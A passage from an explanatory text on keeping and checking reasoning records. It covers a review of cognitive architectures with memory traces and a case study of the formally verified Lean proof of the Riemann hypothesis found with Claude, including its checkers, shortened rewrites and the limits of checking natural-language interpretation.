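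Whether a detailed record is worth keeping depends on how much the system gains from it. Only six of the architectures in the review, about 17 percent, were tested both with and without their record of past reasoning, and five of them did better with it. In one experiment, a tutoring system built on the CARINA architecture recommended available resources 98 percent of the time with memory tracing on and 71 percent of the time with it off.

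The exception was ACT-R, a model of human cognition. Learning from recorded episodes generally made it worse at one problem-solving task, although it helped when the problems were randomised or smaller. Nearly all the architectures were tested in simple settings. MIDCA's garden, for instance, had 100 squares, and in the one experiment in the physical world, a robot played games about as hard as tic-tac-toe. A comparison of full and filtered records on the same tasks would be more useful to a designer deciding how much to keep.

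### Checking the Riemann hypothesis without reading the proof

A record too large for anyone to read can still be easy to check. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

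Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the exported proof took up 61.6 gigabytes. Two independently written checkers accepted it, one in just over three minutes and the other in about 28, on machines running dozens of threads. Some checkers bundled with a newer version of Lean could not process the proof, because one could not read the older version's core library and two did not support a type of definition that the proof used. These failures did not count against the proof, but they show how soon a formal record can become unreadable to the wrong version of a program. Sutherland published the exact versions and file hashes so that others could repeat the checks.

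The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof on four grounds: the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, the code compiles, it proves exactly that statement, and the checkers accept the proof. Software could establish the last three, but the first needed experts in Lean and number theory. They could examine the statement with great care because it is only a few lines long.

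Understanding the argument is taking much longer. Landymore (2026) points out in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge released no paper in ordinary language. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that only one of the roughly 175,000 files contained comments. The final argument makes up only 6.6 percent of the proof, and the rest builds the mathematical tools it uses.

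Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page guide written with the help of AI. Its November version still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. The Clay Mathematics Institute accepts in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) that the proof has been formally verified, but describes "rigorous human understanding" as still to come.

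#### Shorter versions of the same proof

Attempts to shorten the proof show that filtering can achieve little when the problem is the proof's structure. Jay reports that one project could remove at most about 8 percent by deleting code the final theorem did not use. Dehaye (2026) reports in *News from the front lines of AI disruption* that other volunteers cut the proof by about a fifth, to 13.7 million lines.

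On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a complete rewrite. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code, and its readable edition has about 300,000, or 478,000 with comments and blank lines. The readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one, so here too the makers did not consider the shortest proof the easiest to read.

The compact rewrite proves the same theorems as the original. Rubinstein ran six checkers on it, and all six accepted it after five hours.

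#### Valid, but how was it found?

Neither version records how the proof was found, because a Lean proof is a justification, not a trace. It contains what the theorem rests on, in an order that suits the logic, and the theorem doesn't rest on approaches that Claude tried and abandoned. Some of the unused code in the original may be left over from such attempts, but a checker has no way to identify it. The rewrite replaced the whole argument with a much shorter one and left the theorem just as certain, which would make no sense if the text were a history of the search.

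Readers depend on Alpöge's own account for that history. According to the summary in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started in an easier mathematical setting, then steered the search towards one where two ideas could perhaps be combined, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Someone would have to check this account against saved conversations and the model's other output, because a proof checker cannot confirm it.

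#### Why English has no such checker

A checker could verify what follows from a reading of the trout text, but not whether the writer meant that reading. The same was true of the rule about children's fishing licences. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had to decide whether a few lines of Lean stated the hypothesis correctly. A program that reads 1,000 sentences has to make the same kind of decision for each one, usually without an expert to ask.

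The other difficulty is that new information can overturn an interpretation. Adding more mathematics to the library cannot invalidate a complete Lean proof, but the riverside reading can pass every test and still turn out wrong when the next sentence mentions a photo. The knowledge used in the tests also has exceptions, such as the bank with the fish pond.

People can still test a reading by comparing it with those of several independent readers or by checking whether it fits the rest of the text. Asking the writer comes closest to a direct check, but writers are often unavailable, and some will not have noticed that their sentence had a second meaning.
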